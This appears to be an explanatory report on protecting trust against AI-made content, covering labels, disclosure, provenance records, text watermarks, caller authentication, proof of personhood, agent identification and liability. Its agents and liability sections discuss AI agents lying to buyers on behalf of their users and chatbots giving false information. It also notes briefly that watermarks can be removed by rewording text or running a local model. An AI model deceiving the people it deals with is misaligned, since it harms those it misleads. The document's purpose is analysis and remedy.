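A label should stop people from mistaking AI-made content for a genuine photograph or a person's own words. But it indicates how the content was made, not whether it is true, and people sometimes confuse the two. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it was less accurate and made them less willing to share it, even when it was true or a person had written it. Labelling a headline false had an effect about three times as large. Participants seem to have assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines without any human oversight.

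The effect of a label also depends on what it describes. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, randomly assigned 60 high school students in Henan, China, to see social media posts with no AI labels, simple labels or detailed ones. Simple labels increased students' trust in AI accounts that replied to posts, but reduced their trust in news with AI-made pictures and their willingness to share it. Detailed labels strongly reduced news-sharing. With about 20 students in each group, these results are only suggestive, but they are consistent with the idea that people are happy to get a reply from a machine but expect a news photograph to show something that happened.

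A label's wording also affects trust. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Chloe Wittenberg and others, in which calling an image "AI-generated" reduced trust less than suggesting that someone had manipulated it.

Labelling only some items can also make people trust the rest too much. In a 2020 study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, people rated headlines without warnings as more accurate when some false headlines carried fact-check warnings than when none did. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, so that a missing warning no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check. These warnings were about falsehood rather than AI, but incomplete AI labelling could have the same effect.

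Labelling some AI images justifies some extra confidence that unlabelled ones are real. Suppose that 60 of 100 pictures are real, 30 are harmless AI images and 10 are AI images intended to deceive. If honest people label 20 of the harmless ones, the share of AI images among unlabelled pictures falls from 40% to 25%. But all 10 deceptive images are still among the 80 unlabelled pictures, and a viewer who assumes that every AI image has a label will believe they are real. The chance that an unlabelled picture is deceptive also rises, from 10% to 12.5%.

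### The disclosure dilemma

Many people want others to disclose AI use but penalise those who do, as participants did in the experiment with messages about remote work. Sahebi and colleagues call this the disclosure paradox.

Hiding AI use can benefit people because readers often miss it, but disclosure can be the better choice if detection is likely enough. In an invented example, suppose an applicant has used AI to polish a cover letter. Their chance of an interview is 24% if they disclose this, 30% if they keep quiet and the employer doesn't find out, and 10% if they keep quiet and the employer does. If q is the probability that the employer finds out, keeping quiet gives an average chance of (30 − 20q)%, so disclosure is the better choice only if q is above 0.3. The table shows how changing one part of the example affects this threshold.

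| Change to the example | Detection rate above which disclosure pays |
|---|---|
| No change | 30% |
| Employers halve the penalty for disclosure | 15% |
| Applicants whom employers catch hiding AI use never get an interview | 20% |
| Employers take silence as a sign of human writing, and quiet applicants get a 34% chance | 42% |

The last row shows that widespread disclosure can make hiding AI use more rewarding. If most AI users disclose, employers have more reason to think that a letter without a disclosure is the applicant's own work.

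Harsher punishment for hiding AI use would make disclosure more attractive, but it would also hurt people whom employers wrongly accuse of using AI. Reducing the penalty for disclosure would avoid that harm. Altay and Gilardi's participants reacted partly because they assumed no human was involved, so saying exactly what the AI did might help. But Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell however people phrased the disclosure, so better wording alone may not be enough.

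Automatic disclosure removes the choice to stay silent about using AI. The EU takes this approach by requiring suppliers of chatbots and agents to build in the notice. A universal notice might also do less harm, because using AI counts against people most when only some of them use it. But automatic notices are harder to apply to text that people copy from a chatbot into their own email.

Another option is to ask senders to take responsibility for what a message says, rather than disclose how they wrote it. This makes sense for promises, which people in a British experiment kept about equally often whether ChatGPT or the sender had written them. It would help less with an apology, where the recipient wants to know whether the sender chose the words. No trial seems to have compared statements of responsibility with AI labels.

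### Provenance records

Labels and marks identify what AI made. A provenance record can also help people confirm what is genuine, because it contains verifiable data on a file's origin and edits. Such records mainly address forgery and false claims that a real recording is fake.

The most widely supported standard is Content Credentials, from a coalition whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and the BBC. A compatible camera calculates a short code, called a hash, from each photograph, and an altered picture would produce a different hash. The camera uses a secret key to sign the hash and details such as the time and the device. If the photographer crops the picture in compatible software, the software adds a signed entry about the change. A viewer's device can recalculate the hash and check the signatures, and the check fails if the file no longer matches the record.

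The signature protects the record from alteration but not from removal. A screenshot is a new file with no record, and many platforms discard the record when someone uploads a picture. In October 2025, The Washington Post posted an AI-made video with Content Credentials on eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the video's description. In a larger test that year, the publication Indicator posted more than 500 AI-made images and videos on several platforms, which correctly labelled about 30% of them. Both tests took place before the EU's rules applied.

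Platforms may have a commercial reason not to tell users that AI made a piece of media. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports a Cambridge researcher's view that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it.

The lack of a record is also weak evidence that a picture is fake, because few genuine pictures have a record. Suppose 10 of 100 pictures are fake, none of the fakes has a record, and 5% of the genuine pictures do. A picture without a record then has about a 10.5% chance of being fake, only slightly higher than the 10% for all the pictures.

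A valid signature can also be misleading. In 2025, a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued. Even a camera that works properly can sign a real photograph of a staged scene. The signature is evidence of the file's history, but viewers still have to decide whether to believe the person who posted it.

### Watermarks in text

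Copying text into an email strips out any hidden data, so companies put the mark in the choice of words. In one well-known method, a secret key splits the possible next words into two halves, differently at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Software that has the key can count the favoured words in a text and compare the total with what a person writing without the key would produce, which is about half.

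If 120 of 200 words come from the favoured half, that is strong evidence of AI, because chance would produce at least that many only about 0.3% of the time. In a 30-word message, the same proportion is 18 words, and chance would produce at least that many 18% of the time. To make the short message as easy to detect as the long one, the model would have to choose about 23 favoured words out of 30, which would leave it much less freedom to choose the best word.

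Short messages are a problem for watermarking. Uuk reports that the drafters of the EU code set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, because watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. Most text messages are shorter than that, and so are many apologies and notes to a landlord. For longer texts, the effect on quality seems small. Google reported in 2024 that, in a test with nearly 20 million responses, users rated watermarked and ordinary answers from its Gemini chatbot about equally.

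Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will watermark their text. The mark will indicate how likely it is that Claude was involved, but won't identify the user or the conversation. This protects privacy, but the recipient of a fraudulent message can't use the watermark to find out who sent it. Someone who wants to hide AI use can have another model reword the text, or run a downloadable model on their own computer and turn off any watermark.

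The recipient may never see the result of a check. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, points out that a company can fully comply with the marking rule while a person who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from it. The law requires that people get the information no later than when they first see the content, but the European Commission interprets this as the moment when someone decides to check the content and opens a detection tool. Under this interpretation, marking helps journalists and platforms that check material routinely but does little for someone who has no reason to be suspicious.

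### Authenticated phone calls

Phone companies have used a similar system for several years. To combat spoofed numbers, a 2019 law required large American phone companies to start authenticating calls by mid-2021. The caller's company attaches a digital signature to show how much it can vouch for. At the highest level, the company confirms that it knows the customer and that the customer has the right to use the number. At the lowest, it confirms only where the call entered its network. The recipient's company checks the signature and can use the result to display a tick, warn the recipient or help decide whether to block the call.

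The evidence on unwanted calls is mixed. Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024. But YouMail, a company that sells call blocking, estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019, or about 4.9 billion a month, and the estimate for April 2026 is 4.2 billion, only about 14% lower if the two are comparable. Complaints may have fallen because authentication worked, because other tools blocked more calls or because people stopped reporting them. There was no comparison group of similar callers without authentication to help separate these explanations.

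The system has gaps. A call loses its signature when it passes through older telephone equipment, which can't carry it. A fraudster can also obtain a real number and make properly signed calls from it.

The company that signs the call may be careless too. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, had given them the highest level of authentication. It later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty, and regulators fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

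In 2024, Britain's regulator, Ofcom, decided not to introduce call authentication for the time being and to concentrate instead on other measures, such as blocking calls from abroad that falsely display a British number. TalkTalk, one of the first companies to block these calls, reported a 65% fall in complaints about scam calls. The figure compares two periods at a single company, but it suggests that a narrow rule against something honest callers rarely do can help even if not every call is verified.

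Authentication can make it harder to impersonate a bank, but it can't show that an unfamiliar caller is honest. It should therefore help most with calls from organisations and people that the recipient already knows.

### Proof of personhood

One person can use AI to run thousands of accounts that seem to belong to different people. This can make fraud cheaper and mislead readers about what the public thinks. Proof of personhood would limit how many accounts one person can operate.

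Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues set out a version of this idea in 2024 that would not reveal who the person is. An issuer, such as a government, first checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The credential stays on the person's device. When they join a website, the device produces a mathematical proof that they hold a valid credential, along with a pseudonym that works only on that site. The site can recognise someone who tries to open a second account, but two sites can't compare their records to find out that they share a user. These protections depend on cryptography that attackers can't break.

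The best-known deployment is World, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. It scans people's irises and had verified more than ten million people by 2025. EU countries must offer their residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallets are mainly for proving identity or facts such as age, but the European Commission suggests that AI agents could also use them to prove whom they represent.

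Privacy is the main objection to World. In 2024, Spanish and Hong Kong authorities ordered it to stop collecting iris data, and in 2025 Brazil banned it from paying people for scans. A scheme that checks documents would avoid iris scans but exclude people without them. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people lack official proof of identity. Adler and colleagues also warn that issuers could gain too much power, because someone who loses their credential could lose access to much of the internet. They recommend several issuers, but then one person could get a credential from each.

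People can also sell their credentials. In 2023, news outlets reported that people in China were buying World accounts for as little as $30. At that price, proof of personhood would make false accounts too expensive for a spammer who makes $5 from each one, but not for a romance fraudster who makes an average of $200.

A related problem arises when the issuer doesn't check properly. In 2022, Twitter began selling the blue tick, which it had previously used to mark accounts it had verified. Someone bought one for an account that imitated the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. People believed the announcement partly because they were used to the tick meaning that an account was verified.

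Even a perfect credential would not show who wrote a message. A verified human can still have AI write an apology or a dating profile, so the credential would not restore writing as a sign of effort or character. No published trial seems to have tested whether such credentials make people more trusting, and the case for them rests mostly on argument.

### Assistants and agents

Other protections change how AI tools behave. Röttger and colleagues showed that an assistant can offer drafts that give readers a more accurate impression of the user. But users liked those drafts less, so companies that compete for users have little reason to offer them.

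Agents could also refuse to lie for their users. An explicit ban on misreporting worked best in the die-roll experiments. Such a ban makes an agent more trustworthy whether or not the other side knows about it. It is most practical when a company knows in advance what its agent will have to report, such as the mileage of a used car.

EU rules now require agents to identify themselves and the person they represent. The European Commission says suppliers often can't predict each encounter, so they should design an agent to do this whenever it is reasonably likely to deal with a person. Someone who knows whom an agent represents can complain to that person, warn others or go to court. This could discourage the agent's user from lying, although nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

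Companies that disclose their use of chatbots can lose sales. In a field experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human. When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as skilled workers did. Telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80%. The customers may have been right to want a human adviser for a loan, but a loss this large gives companies a strong reason to hide or delay disclosure.

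### Platforms that reward civility

Platforms can change what people see of others without rewriting anyone's words. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested this during the 2024 US election campaign with a browser extension that reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X. For ten days, some users saw fewer posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. Compared with a control group, they felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. Users who saw more such posts felt about 2 points colder.

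This is a small change, and the trial was about political opponents rather than people in general. But unlike AI tools that soften messages, it left the visible posts in their authors' own words, so readers could judge those authors as well as before. The new selection may still mislead readers if hostile people are more common than their feed suggests.

Displaying rules can also improve how people behave. Nathan Matias worked with a large science forum on Reddit to post the community's rules at the top of some discussions, chosen at random. Across 2,190 discussions, newcomers' comments were about 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules when these were posted, and more newcomers took part. Readers of the discussions with posted rules would have had a sound reason to trust strangers more, because the strangers were behaving better.

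### Liability

Making people and companies liable for lies their AI agents tell buyers gives them a reason to prevent those lies. Suppose a lie about a used car earns the seller $200, and one cheated buyer in ten can prove it. The seller would have to pay $2,000 in each proven case for lying to stop being profitable on average. Liability works better if agents must also identify their users and keep records of their messages, because more buyers could then prove the lie. If half of them could, a payment of $400 would be enough.

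Courts can sometimes apply existing law to false statements by chatbots. In 2022, a customer asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly said he could claim the discount after the trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

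It is less clear who should pay when a private person gives an agent a vague goal and the agent lies to achieve it. The user benefits from the lie, but the developer can often prevent it more easily, for example by forbidding false statements about goods for sale. Developers would have less reason to add such limits if only users were liable, while users could ask for lies at no risk to themselves if liability fell only on developers.

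New EU rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, apply to software as well as physical goods. They cover compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they won't help someone whose only loss was overpaying because of an agent's lie. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

The case for liability rests mainly on economic reasoning and experience with other products, not on trials with AI agents. Liability could also have the same drawback as other strict guarantees. In Kuwabara's simulated market, contracts with fines left people less trusting once the contracts ended.

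### Trust, trustworthiness and the strength of the evidence

The protections with the best experimental support are not always the ones that lawmakers have chosen.

| Protection | Main effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels | Less trust in labelled content, whether or not it deserves it | Randomised trials |
| Provenance records and watermarks | Better information about a file or text, for those who check | Technical tests and audits |
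| Caller authentication | Harder to fake a number | Trends over time, with no comparison group |
| Proof of personhood | More expensive to run many accounts | Argument and early deployments |
| Explicit bans on lying by AI agents | More trustworthy agents | Laboratory experiments |
| Posting a community's rules | More trustworthy behaviour | Randomised trial on a real forum |
| Less hostile feeds | Warmer feelings towards opponents | Randomised trial on a real platform |
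| Liability | More trustworthy users and developers | Mostly argument |

None of these trials measured generalized trust over a long period, but the different start dates of the new laws could help researchers do so. Large platforms must show provenance data in California from January 2027, while many other places have no such rule. Researchers could compare how trust changes in California and in similar states, as they did with television signals and broadband, but only if platforms limit the notices to places where the law requires them.
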